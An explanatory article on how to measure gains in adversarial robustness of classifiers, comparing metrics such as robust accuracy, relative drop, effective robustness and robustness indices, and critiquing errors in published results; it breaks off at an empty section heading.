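# How to Measure Gains in Adversarial Robustness

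## What does it mean to say that a model has become more robust?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model stays correct on inputs deliberately altered to make it fail. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "gibbon" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Researchers had shown by 2004 that altered emails could get past simple spam filters, according to a taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks with altered inputs. Researchers have since proposed many defences, usually with a table showing that the defended model makes fewer errors under attack than some other model. The difference in errors measures the effect of the defence only if the two models are otherwise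 the same, and they can differ in many other ways.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, within stated limits, to make a model err. The best-known one comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added a faint pattern of noise, computed from the network itself, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence (figures from the caption of a reprint in *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology overview). A person sees no difference between the two pictures. No value in the image changed by more than 0.007 on the network's internal scale, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can represent. The noise is too small to survive in a standard 8-bit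 PNG file, according to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), so the example assumes an idealised attacker who can write numbers directly into the model's input.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such a small change can matter. The model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves each of $n$ values by $\varepsilon$, always in the direction that pushes the total towards a wrong answer, and the weights have average size $m$, the total shifts by $\varepsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.007, the total shifts by about 10.5, although no single value has changed visibly. They claim that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

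A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). In malware detection, for instance, the only error of interest may be a malicious program classified as harmless.

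A threat model usually limits the attacker with one number, the perturbation budget ε. This is the largest change allowed to an input, measured by a stated norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm caps the change to each value separately. The $\ell_2$ norm caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255, so the attacker can change a brightness of 100, on a scale from 0 to 255, to anything from 92 to 108. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard of defended classifiers built around fixed budgets of this kind. It remains the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field, according to *VanillaBench* (2026).

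The budget rests on the assumption that a change of this size does not alter the true class. This assumption fails when the budget is large enough. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 for pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker can turn any image into a plain grey square, and no classifier can then do better than guessing.

### How the attacks work

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower the loss, a number that is high when the output is wrong. An attacker instead adjusts the input to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss.

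The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, uses this information once:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights and $L$ the loss. FGSM moves every pixel up or down by the full budget in a single step. It is designed for speed and, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) states explicitly, is not guaranteed to find the most damaging change. The gradient describes how the loss changes at the starting point, and the loss may change differently a full step away.

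Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and computes a new gradient at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves the altered input back inside the budget when a step takes it outside. Although the attack is called projected gradient descent, it increases the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used 7 steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on a scale from 0 to 255, to train their CIFAR-10 model, and 20 such steps for their hardest test. They started each search from a random point inside the budget. Seven steps of 2 could change a pixel by as much as 14, so the projection is needed to keep the change within 8.

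Both methods are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's design and weights and can therefore compute gradients. An attacker without that knowledge can use two main kinds of black-box attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the target, which often works because different models tend to err on the same altered inputs. In a query attack, the attacker submits inputs to the target and works from its outputs, which may be confidence scores or only the final label. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so, as Carlini and colleagues put it, robustness against white-box attacks implies robustness against black-box attacks, but not the reverse.

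Adversarial training is a defence in which an attack such as PGD alters the training inputs against the current state of the model, and the model then learns from the altered inputs with their correct labels. In the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, the aim is to find the weights with the lowest average loss when the attacker always picks the worst permitted change δ:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

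### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy, C, is the share of unaltered inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy has a strict definition and a practical one. Under the strict definition, given by Croce and colleagues, an input counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every permitted perturbation. Computing this accuracy exactly is intractable in general, and for the usual norms it is NP-hard even for single-layer networks.

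In practice, researchers therefore run an attack and measure the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly. From here on, "robust accuracy", A, means this share under a stated attack. If the attack fails on an image, a better attack might still find an adversarial example, so A can overestimate accuracy under the worst permitted attack but never underestimate it.

The words "under a stated attack" carry a lot of weight. Mądry and colleagues report these accuracies for one and the same CIFAR-10 model:

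- 87.3% on unaltered images
- 86.0% under PGD examples transferred from an undefended copy of the network
- 56.1% under white-box FGSM
- 45.8% under white-box PGD with 20 steps

The weights are identical in all four lines, but accuracy under attack varies by 40 points depending on what the attacker knows and how hard the attacker tries.

A report should also state which samples its accuracy figures cover. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation of a software library for testing image models, distinguishes "robust" performance, measured over all samples, from "adversarial" performance, measured over only the samples that the model got right before the attack. If a model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly when they are clean and 400 correctly after the attack, its robust performance is 40% and its adversarial performance is 50%. In this terminology, A is always robust performance.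 Some papers instead report the relative drop, (C − A)/C, which is the share of clean accuracy lost under attack.

### Training, validation and test data

Training determines a network's weights. Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose, such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and the attack budget in adversarial training. Researchers fit the weights on training data, compare hyperparameter settings on separate validation data, and compute the reported score on test data not used for either.

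The first separation is needed because a model that merely repeats the labels it has already seen would score perfectly on its own training data and be useless on anything new, as *Cross-validation*, in the user guide of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, points out. The second separation guards against a similar mistake in choosing settings. Somebody who tries fifty settings and keeps the one with the best test score has fitted the settings to that test set, even though no model was trained on it. The chosen setting may be good, but its score is biased, and an unbiased estimate needs data that has not been used for training or for choosing settings, as PyChemAuth's *Optimizing Models with Cross-Validation* explains in a worked example.

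K-fold cross-validation makes better use of scarce data. With 1,000 labelled images and k = 5, the researcher splits the images into five folds of 200, trains on four and scores on the fifth, then repeats this until each fold has been used once for validation. The result is the average of the five scores. Using those scores both to choose the hyperparameters and to report performance is called single-loop cross-validation. Nested cross-validation adds an outer loop that scores the result on data that wasn't used to choose the hyperparameters.

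A selection rule is the score, together with the data it is computed on, that researchers use to pick hyperparameters or a training checkpoint (a saved state of the model partway through training). Researchers studying robustness must also decide which score to use, a choice that doesn't arise with ordinary accuracy. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, its error on clean validation digits had levelled off, but its error on adversarial validation digits had not. They chose the number of training passes by the adversarial error. If they had used the clean error, they could well have stopped at a different point and ended up with a different network.

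### The gain as a controlled comparison

The quantity to be measured is now easy to write down. Let D be the defended model and B the baseline, which is the model without the new defence or with an older one. The robustness gain is

$$G = A_D - A_B$$

with both accuracies taken at the same threat model, under the same attack, on the same test inputs and after the same selection rule. The subtraction is trivial, and the difficulty lies in the conditions. The table below uses invented numbers. In the first row everything matches: an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, PGD with 20 steps, a full test set of 10,000 images, and checkpoints chosen by robust accuracy on validation data. Each later row changes one condition for the defended model and leaves the baseline alone.

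| What differs for the defended model | Baseline, A | Defended, A | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 43% | +3 points |
| Threat model: budget of 6/255 | 40% | 51% | +11 points |
| Attack: FGSM | 40% | 52% | +12 points |
| Test inputs: 1,000 of the easier images | 40% | 46% | +6 points |
| Selection rule: checkpoint chosen by clean accuracy | 40% | 39% | −1 point |

The defence's true gain is 3 points in every comparison. Three of the mismatches inflate the measured gain and the last makes it negative, so a careless comparison can also hide a defence that works. The direction of the error depends on which model is treated unfavourably. If the baseline's checkpoint, rather than the defended model's, were chosen by clean accuracy, the measured gain would probably go up.

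The RobustBench leaderboard tests every model on a given list with the same perturbation budget and the same standard set of attacks, but the models differ in architecture and training data. In a 2021 snapshot of its CIFAR-10 list, two models from the same paper ranked first and third, with robust accuracies of 66.56% and 64.58%. The first-place model used extra training data, and the two also had different architectures, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole gap of about 2 points to either difference.

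Even with all four conditions met, the measured gain can be wrong. Write $A^*$ for accuracy under the worst permitted attack, and $s = A - A^*$ for the amount by which the attack actually used overstates it. Then

$$G = (A^*_D - A^*_B) + (s_D - s_B)$$

The first bracket is the gain we want to measure. The second is zero only if the attack falls short by the same amount on both models, and running identical code on both does not ensure that. Suppose the attack in the first row of the table overstates the baseline's accuracy by 1 point and the defended model's by 5, because something in the defence interferes with it. The true accuracies are then 39% and 38%, so the apparent gain of 3 points is really a loss of 1. "The same attack" is therefore best read as the same varied collection of attacks, each adapted to the model being tested, with an input counted as lost if any of them succeeds. Carlini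 and colleagues recommend this kind of per-input scoring over statements that one defence holds up better against attack X and another against attack Y.

A measured gain in robustness can be misleading for five reasons. First, the same two accuracies can look like a large gain or a small one, depending on the metric used to combine them. Second, testing on inputs also used for training or choosing settings may inflate one model's score more than the other's. Third, the models may be tuned unequally. For example, the new defence may get a careful search for settings that make it robust, while the baseline keeps settings chosen for clean accuracy. Fourth, the attack can be too weak or contain a bug. Fifth, the scores depend partly on chance, because a different random seed or sample of test images would have given somewhat different numbers for both models.

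## Should a gain be stated as a relative drop, a difference in points or accuracy under attack?

Researchers should usually state a gain as the difference in accuracy under attack, and give both models' clean accuracies beside it. Many papers instead report how much accuracy a model loses under attack, either in points or as a share of its clean accuracy. Those figures are harder to interpret, because a model can lose less either by getting more attacked inputs right or by getting fewer clean inputs right.

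### Five measures from the same counts

Suppose a researcher runs a model on n inputs, and runs it again after an attack has altered them. Let s be the number of inputs that stay right, l the number that turn from right to wrong, and r the number that turn from wrong to right. The remaining inputs are wrong both times. Clean accuracy and robust accuracy are then

$$C = \frac{s+l}{n}, \qquad A = \frac{s+r}{n}$$

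The same counts give the absolute drop, in points, and the relative drop:

$$C - A = \frac{l-r}{n}, \qquad \frac{C-A}{C} = \frac{l-r}{s+l}$$

Retention, A/C, is the share of clean accuracy that remains. It equals one minus the relative drop, so it carries the same information. The conditional attack success rate, l/(s + l), is the share of initially correctly classified inputs that the model misclassifies under attack.

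The relative drop is smaller than the conditional success rate by r/(s + l), where s is the number of images that stay right under attack, l the number that turn wrong and r the number that turn right. Take 1,000 images, with s = 500, l = 200 and r = 40. Clean accuracy is 70% and robust accuracy is 54%. The relative drop is 160/700, or 22.9%, while the conditional success rate is 200/700, or 28.6%. The difference arises because the relative drop subtracts the 40 images that turn right from the 200 that turn wrong.

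Under worst-case scoring r is always zero, because the attacker can leave an input alone, so an input that the model already gets wrong also counts as wrong under attack. In a transfer attack r can be above zero if the researcher scores only the altered images, since a change that fools the substitute model may push the target from a wrong answer to the right one. For example, the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell from 87.3% to 86.0% under transferred examples, a relative drop of 1.5%. Those two accuracies fit a case where 1.3% of the images turned wrong and none turned right, but also one where 5% turned wrong and 3.7% turned right. The conditional success rate would be 1.5% in the first case and 5.7% in the second.

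### The case for dividing by clean accuracy

Guerranti, Yi and colleagues (2023) defined the relative drop, which they called Relative Adversarial Accuracy Drop, in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods*. They tested whether contrastive learning makes models of graphs more robust. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as scientific papers joined by citations. Contrastive learning trains a network without labels by teaching it to give similar internal representations to altered copies of the same input. In their tests, the attacker could add or remove up to 5% of a graph's edges.

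They divided by C because they compared models and datasets with very different clean accuracies, and cared about robustness rather than performance on any one dataset. This is reasonable, since a model can't lose more points than it has. A 20-point loss takes away about a fifth of a model's accuracy if it starts at 95%, but a third if it starts at 60%. One of their baselines, an ordinary supervised network called a GCN, lost 18.2 points on the citation dataset Cora and 16.3 points on Citeseer, a harder citation dataset. Its clean accuracy was 77.6% on Cora and 64.0% on Citeseer, so the relative loss was larger on Citeseer, at 25.5% against 23.5%. The ratio is the more sensible comparison if the question is how much of a working system an attacker can break.

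The ratio works less well for choosing between two models on the same data. On Citeseer, under the most damaging attack, the GCN scored 47.69% and GraphCL, a contrastive model, scored 46.53%. GraphCL nevertheless had the smaller relative drop, 21.89% against 25.46%, because its clean accuracy was more than 4 points lower. Whoever reads the relative drop alone would pick GraphCL, which was the less accurate model both with and without the attack. (The gap under attack is small, and each model's score varied by about 2 points between training runs, so neither is clearly the better one under attack.)

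Guerranti and colleagues also average the difference in relative drop between a model and a reference across datasets. They write that a positive value means the model outperforms the reference, but their formula subtracts the reference's drop from the model's, so a positive value means the model loses a larger share of its accuracy. For AD-GCL, another contrastive model, the formula gives +18.6 points against the GCN over three collections of graphs, and AD-GCL's accuracy under attack averaged 13.6 points lower than the GCN's. This mistake is easy to make when lower values are better. They also place the relative drop between 0 and 1, which holds only if A is no higher than C. The relative drop is negative if the attack corrects more predictions than it makes wrong.

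### How a worse model can get a better ratio

The main objection to these ratios appeared three years before that paper, in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2020), which itself used retention as its robustness score. An untrained model that guesses at random is about as accurate on altered images as on clean ones, so its retention is about 1 and it looks completely robust. To avoid this problem, Laugros and colleagues compared the scores of two models only after checking that their clean accuracies were similar.

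Even a modest difference in clean accuracy means that networks with the same retention have different accuracy on distorted images. In experiments on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, an ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 73.3%, and a network trained with a new form of adversarial training had 69.4%. Both had a retention of 0.76 when the colours of the images were distorted. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives an accuracy on the distorted images of about 55.7% for the ordinary network and 52.7% for the adversarially trained one.

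The invented cases below show how far the measures can diverge.

| Model | Clean, C | Robust, A | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 50% | 45 points | 47.4% |
| Q | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 25.0% |
| Baseline | 95% | 40% | 55 points | 57.9% |
| Baseline plus defence | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 50.0% |

Model Q has the smaller drop by both measures, mainly because its clean accuracy is low to begin with, but model P gets more attacked inputs right. It's hard to think of a use for which Q would be the better choice on these figures. If an attacker alters a share q of the inputs, overall accuracy is (1 − q)C + qA, where C is clean accuracy and A is accuracy under attack. P is ahead at every value of q, by 35 points when no inputs are attacked and by 5 points when all of them are.

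The conditional success rate has the same problem. Under worst-case scoring it equals the relative drop, so it also favours Q. The rate for P covers the 95% of inputs that P classified correctly, while the rate for Q covers only 60%, which are probably easier inputs on average. Scoring both models on the inputs that both classified correctly would remove this mismatch, but would leave out the inputs that only P could handle.

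In the other pair, a defence lowers clean accuracy from 95% to 80% and leaves robust accuracy at 40%. The relative drop improves from 57.9% to 50%, although the defended model classifies no more attacked inputs correctly than the baseline. Out of 1,000 inputs, each model classifies 400 correctly under attack. The attack turns 550 of the baseline's correct answers wrong but only 400 of the defended model's, because the defended model gets 150 more inputs wrong before any attack. A paper that reported only the relative drop could present this as a gain of almost 8 points.

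The relative drop shrinks whenever robust accuracy falls by a smaller proportion than clean accuracy. If a defence takes clean accuracy from 95% to 76% and robust accuracy from 40% to 36%, the relative drop goes from 57.9% to 52.6%, even though the model has got worse on both kinds of input. The relative drop can also stay the same when robust accuracy rises. Better training data might raise clean accuracy from 60% to 90% and robust accuracy from 30% to 45%, a gain of 15 points under attack, but the relative drop would be 50% before and after.

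Any bias in the measured clean accuracy also biases the ratio, but it doesn't affect robust accuracy, which is calculated without clean accuracy.

### Correcting for chance

The random guesser suggests an obvious repair, which is to count only the accuracy that a model has above chance:

$$\frac{C-A}{C-c}$$

Here c is the accuracy of guessing, which is 1/K for K equally common classes. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 60% to 55% under attack. The ordinary relative drop is 8.3% whatever the number of classes. With two classes, the corrected drop is 5/10, or 50%, because the model has lost half of its advantage over guessing. With ten classes, it is 5/50, or 10%. A model that only guesses has an ordinary drop of 0, which makes it look perfectly robust, but its corrected drop is 0/0, which is undefined.

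The corrected figure becomes unstable when accuracy is close to chance. A two-class model with C = 52% and A = 51% has a corrected drop of 50%. On a test set of 1,000 inputs, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If sampling error moved C alone by just 1 point, the corrected drop would become 67% with a higher C or zero with a lower one.

The right value of c also depends on how common each class is. If 90% of emails are legitimate, a filter that labels everything legitimate is right 90% of the time. For a filter whose accuracy falls from 92% to 90% under attack, the corrected drop is 4.8% with c = 50% and 100% with c = 90%. The higher figure is closer to the truth, because the attacked filter does no better than having no filter.

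Accuracy under attack can also fall well below chance, because an attacker steers the model towards wrong answers. The ordinary network of Laugros and colleagues had a retention of 0.00 under PGD, although guessing among 100 classes would be right 1% of the time. For the GCN of Guerranti and colleagues on DD, a collection of protein graphs in two classes, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 8.6%. With c = 50%, the corrected drop is 307%. Chance is still a useful benchmark, because a defender can always ignore the input and guess, but a share of more than 100% has no natural interpretation.

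Subtracting chance deals with models whose accuracy is close to chance, but it doesn't solve the larger problem because it barely changes the comparison between two competent models. With ten classes, the corrected drop is 52.9% for model P in the table and 30% for model Q, so Q still comes out ahead despite being the worse model. The useless defence also still seems to help, because the corrected drop falls from 64.7% to 57.1%.

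### Subtracting what clean accuracy predicts

A more ambitious approach is to estimate how well a typical model with the same clean accuracy would do, and to credit a model only with the excess. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls this excess "effective robustness". The paper mainly studies natural distribution shift, where the test images differ from the training images but nobody has altered them. One of its test sets, ImageNetV2, was made by repeating the procedure that produced ImageNet's own test images, yet models still do worse on it.

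They begin with two models, one that goes from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on the shifted set, and one that goes from 90% to 76%. They would call the model with 75% more robust, since it loses 5 points rather than 14. To make the comparison precise they define

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted set, and β is the accuracy on the shifted set that an ordinary model with the same acc₁ would have. They estimated β from 78 ImageNet models with no special robustness training. After a logit transformation, ln(x/(1 − x)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, these models lie almost exactly on a straight line for ImageNetV2. Suppose the line predicts 70% on the shifted set for a model at 80%, and 81% for a model at 90%. The two models in the example then have an effective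 robustness of +5 and −5 points.

Taori and colleagues saw that this measure could also reward a useless defence, because a defence can raise ρ while lowering both accuracies. So they added a companion measure,

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f)$$

where f′ is the model with the defence and f the model without it. They call τ relative robustness, a confusing name, since it's a plain difference in points and not a ratio. It has the same form as the robustness gain G. They ask a useful defence to be positive on both measures.

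Adversarially trained models show why both measures are necessary. One test scored each model on its worst frame within a short stretch of video whose frames look alike to people. On the dataset ImageNet-Vid-Robust, adversarially trained models had an average ρ of +6.7 points, which means they did better than their clean accuracy would predict. But their average τ was −8.5 points, because they had lost so much clean accuracy that the models without adversarial training still got more of the worst frames right. On a second video dataset, ρ was +4.9 and τ was −0.7. τ alone is enough to decide whether to use adversarial training for this task.

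Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, that effective robustness depends heavily on the clean test set used in β. Earlier work had credited CLIP models, which learn from web images and their captions rather than from ImageNet's labels, with unusually high effective robustness. CLIP models trained on YFCC, a caption dataset, did seem more robust than ImageNet models when clean accuracy was measured on ImageNet, but less robust when it was measured on YFCC images. A model scores lower on a clean test set that doesn't match its training data, so the line predicts a low score for it on the shifted set, and its actual score exceeds that prediction.

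They solved this by predicting shifted accuracy from both clean accuracies at once, which replaces the line with a plane. The average effective robustness of CLIP models trained on LAION, another caption dataset, fell from 5.96 points to 0.00, and that of YFCC models fell from 2.59 to 0.77. The plane also predicted much better than the line. In the comparison with LAION on one shifted test set of artistic renditions, the share of variance explained rose from 0.216 to 0.982. The result held up reasonably well on LAION models left out of the fit, whose apparent advantage shrank from 22.59 points to 1.30.

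This is good evidence that most of the earlier advantage came from the choice of clean test set. However, Shi and colleagues note that their method requires knowledge of the training data, which developers often keep private, and assumes that accuracies follow a regular trend. That assumption sometimes fails. Taori and colleagues found a sharp bend instead of a line on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because one particular network misclassified them. Models weaker than that network scored close to chance, and stronger ones improved by at least 8 points on ImageNet-A for every extra point on ImageNet.

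At the usual budgets, a strong white-box attack leaves an undefended network with almost no correct answers, however accurate it is on clean images. The predicted accuracy β is then close to zero for every model, so effective robustness ρ is almost the same as robust accuracy. Effective robustness would be more informative at very small budgets, or if the baseline models were adversarially trained. It also doesn't carry over from one kind of test to another. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of −0.05 between effective robustness under adversarial attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

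### Indices that average over budgets

All the measures so far use a single perturbation budget. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, proposed a Robustness Index that averages accuracy over every budget from zero to a maximum:

$$RI = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{max}} \int_0^{\varepsilon_{max}} A(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

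They tested small neural networks that detect phishing websites and malicious network traffic, at ten budgets from 0 to 0.3 in standardised units. The index is also sensitive to clean accuracy, but in the opposite direction from the relative drop. Their appendix derives the approximation

$$RI \approx C + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon_{max}\, A'(0)$$

where A′(0) is the initial slope of the accuracy curve and is normally negative. If two curves fall at the same rate and one starts 10 points higher, its index is about 10 points higher. A defence that improves clean accuracy and does nothing to flatten the curve will therefore register as a gain in robustness.

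The choice of maximum budget can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model's accuracy falls in a straight line from 90% to 30% as the budget goes from 0 to 0.3, while a second model's falls in a straight line from 70% to 55% over the same range. With a maximum budget of 0.3, their indices are 0.60 and 0.625, so the second model ranks higher. With a maximum of 0.1, the indices are 0.80 and 0.675, so the first does.

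The published results also include a number that can't be right under worst-case scoring. For network traffic, adversarial training raised the index under PGD from 0.73 to 0.92, while clean accuracy after training was 0.73. The index is an average of accuracies, and none of them should exceed the clean accuracy, because the attacker may leave the input unchanged. An index of 0.92 would mean that the attack corrected the classifier's mistakes far more often than it caused new ones. An error in the attack, the scoring or the table seems more likely. The index under FGSM, 0.78, also exceeds the clean accuracy.

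The PGD attack was weak. It took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1 from where the search started, although the budgets went up to 0.3. On the phishing data at the largest budget, the undefended model still had an accuracy of about 72% under PGD, but only 30% under the simpler FGSM. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute this to feature scaling and the projection step, but the number of steps is a simpler explanation. Readers can't see any of this from the index, but a table of accuracies at each budget would have shown it.

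*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) argues that a classifier below some minimum accuracy is useless, so differences below that level shouldn't count. Its index is the area under the accuracy curve up to the budget at which accuracy falls below a threshold. The paper contrasts this with an older index, the Accuracy-Robustness Area, which counts all the area above chance, including accuracies too low to be useful.

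A threshold makes sense if it comes from the application. In an example from McCoppin and colleagues, a mail-sorting system might cost more than it saves once its error rate passes 5%. But the choice of threshold also affects which model ranks first. When they compared four CIFAR-10 models, the undefended one ranked first at thresholds above about 95%, and a model trained against small perturbations ranked first between 85% and 95%. At lower thresholds, the best model was one trained against larger perturbations. Somebody who sees the curves before choosing the threshold can probably choose one that favours the model they prefer.

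Worst-case robustness can also fall below random guessing even as average robustness rises, according to a finding by Dai and colleagues cited in *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research. The worst case matters because an attacker who can choose the budget or the method will choose whichever the model resists least.

### Which question each measure answers

| Measure | Formula | Question |
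|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | A | How often is the model right when every input is under attack? |
| Robustness gain | A of the defended model − A of the baseline | How many more attacked inputs does the defence get right? |
| Absolute drop | C − A | How many points of accuracy does the attack cost this model? |
| Relative drop | (C − A)/C | What share of its clean accuracy does the model lose? |
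| Retention | A/C | What share of its clean accuracy does the model keep? |
| Conditional success rate | l/(s + l) | How often does the attack break an answer that was right? |
| Chance-corrected drop | (C − A)/(C − c) | How much of its advantage over guessing does the model lose? |
| Effective robustness | acc₂ − β(acc₁) | Does the model beat others with the same clean accuracy? |
| Robustness Index | Average of A(ε) | How accurate is the model on average, if all budgets up to the maximum are equally likely? |

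Somebody deciding whether to adopt a defence needs the robustness gain and the change in clean accuracy. The relative drop is more useful for comparing the damage across datasets of unequal difficulty. If a paper reports C and A, readers can compute both drops and retention, and also the chance-corrected drop if they know the class frequencies. They can't recover C and A from a ratio alone, since a relative drop of 50% fits both a fall from 80% to 40% and a fall from 20% to 10%. To compute the conditional success rate, readers also need the number of inputs that changed from wrong to right under attack, unless the scoring rules them out. For language models, "attack success rate" has further meanings, because an attacker may try the same request many times.

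## What does a single accuracy figure leave out?

Robust accuracy at a single perturbation budget leaves out how much the defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, how the model performs at other budgets, which inputs it gets wrong, and how often it gives no prediction. Any of these can change which of two models is the better choice.

### The cost on unaltered inputs

Robustness papers usually give the clean accuracy of the defended model, but rarely that of an undefended one. A reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% can't tell whether the defence lowered it by 2 points or 10. In *VanillaBench*, Niklas Bunzel calculated this gap for 186 adversarially trained models from four RobustBench lists. The gap is the model's clean accuracy minus that of an undefended reference, so a negative number is a loss.

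Bunzel used several references, because "an undefended model" can mean many things. The most demanding is the highest accuracy on Papers with Code, a website that collects published results, and a less demanding one is the median result there. The closest to a controlled comparison is an undefended network with the same architecture.

| List | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to same architecture | Same, exact matches only |
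|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

Even the ten most robust models on each list averaged lower clean accuracy than the best undefended model, by 5.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the $\ell_\infty$ budget, 13.1 on ImageNet and 21.2 on CIFAR-100. A few defended models beat an undefended network of the same or a similar architecture, but by at most 0.4 points.

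The accuracy gap between a defended model and the best model overstates how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because the gap also reflects differences in architecture and training data. On ImageNet, the best result, 91.0%, came from CoCa, which also learned from captioned images, whereas 29 of the 30 defended models used no extra data. Bunzel computed a second set of references without extra data, but its best result is also 91.0%, probably because the website didn't label CoCa as using extra data.

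The architecture comparison has a different weakness. For 94 of its 184 matches nobody had published an undefended accuracy for the exact architecture, so Bunzel used a related one as a proxy. At least one proxy on CIFAR-100 looks wrong. The most robust model there has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, supposedly 20.21 points below its proxy, which puts the proxy at 95.34%. That is exactly the figure the paper gives for the same proxy network on CIFAR-10, a much easier task, and a similar network scores only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. If a CIFAR-10 number slipped into the CIFAR-100 comparison, the gap of 17.5 points is too large. The 14.0 points from exact matches are safer, although they rest on only ten models. (Some figure captions also disagree with the tables, giving 99.44% instead of 99.28% for one CIFAR-10 reference. The tables are the ones to trust, since the gaps in them follow from the accuracies.)

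Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. Let C₀ and A₀ be the clean and robust accuracy of the undefended model, and C₁ and A₁ those of the defended one. If every error costs the same, the two models do equally well when the share of attacked inputs is

$$q = \frac{C_0 - C_1}{(C_0 - C_1) + (A_1 - A_0)}$$

For an average model on the first list, C₀ − C₁ is about 7.6 points. If the attack leaves the undefended network with no correct answers, A₁ − A₀ is about 53.4 points and q is about 12%, so the defence improves overall accuracy only if an attacker has altered more than about one input in eight. If an error on an attacked input is ten times as harmful as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to about 1.4%. Carlini and colleagues likewise say that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are rare and their consequences mild.

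The balance between the two accuracies also shifts while a model trains. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) took models pretrained on a large general collection of images and fine-tuned them on smaller, more specific datasets. They tried seven fine-tuning methods and measured both accuracies every 50 steps at first, then less often. On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, accuracy under PGD rose to about 25% by step 400 and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy climbed to about 90%. These models had no defence and the budget was only 1/255, so the results are weak evidence about adversarially trained models. But they show that someone who tracks only clean accuracy could train well past the point where robustness peaks.

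To compare the seven methods, Li and colleagues kept the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both accuracies, plotted them as a curve (a Pareto frontier) and measured the area under it. The area reflects both accuracies, but as a single number it again doesn't show which one is responsible. It is also easy to misreport. The abstract says that the area for Compacter, a method that inserts small trainable modules into the network, is 57.5% above average on Caltech256. The areas in the paper's table give 24%, and the 57.5% is the result for a dataset of dog breeds. On Caltech256, Compacter scored 0.34 and a simpler method scored 0.33.

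### Other budgets and more persistent attackers

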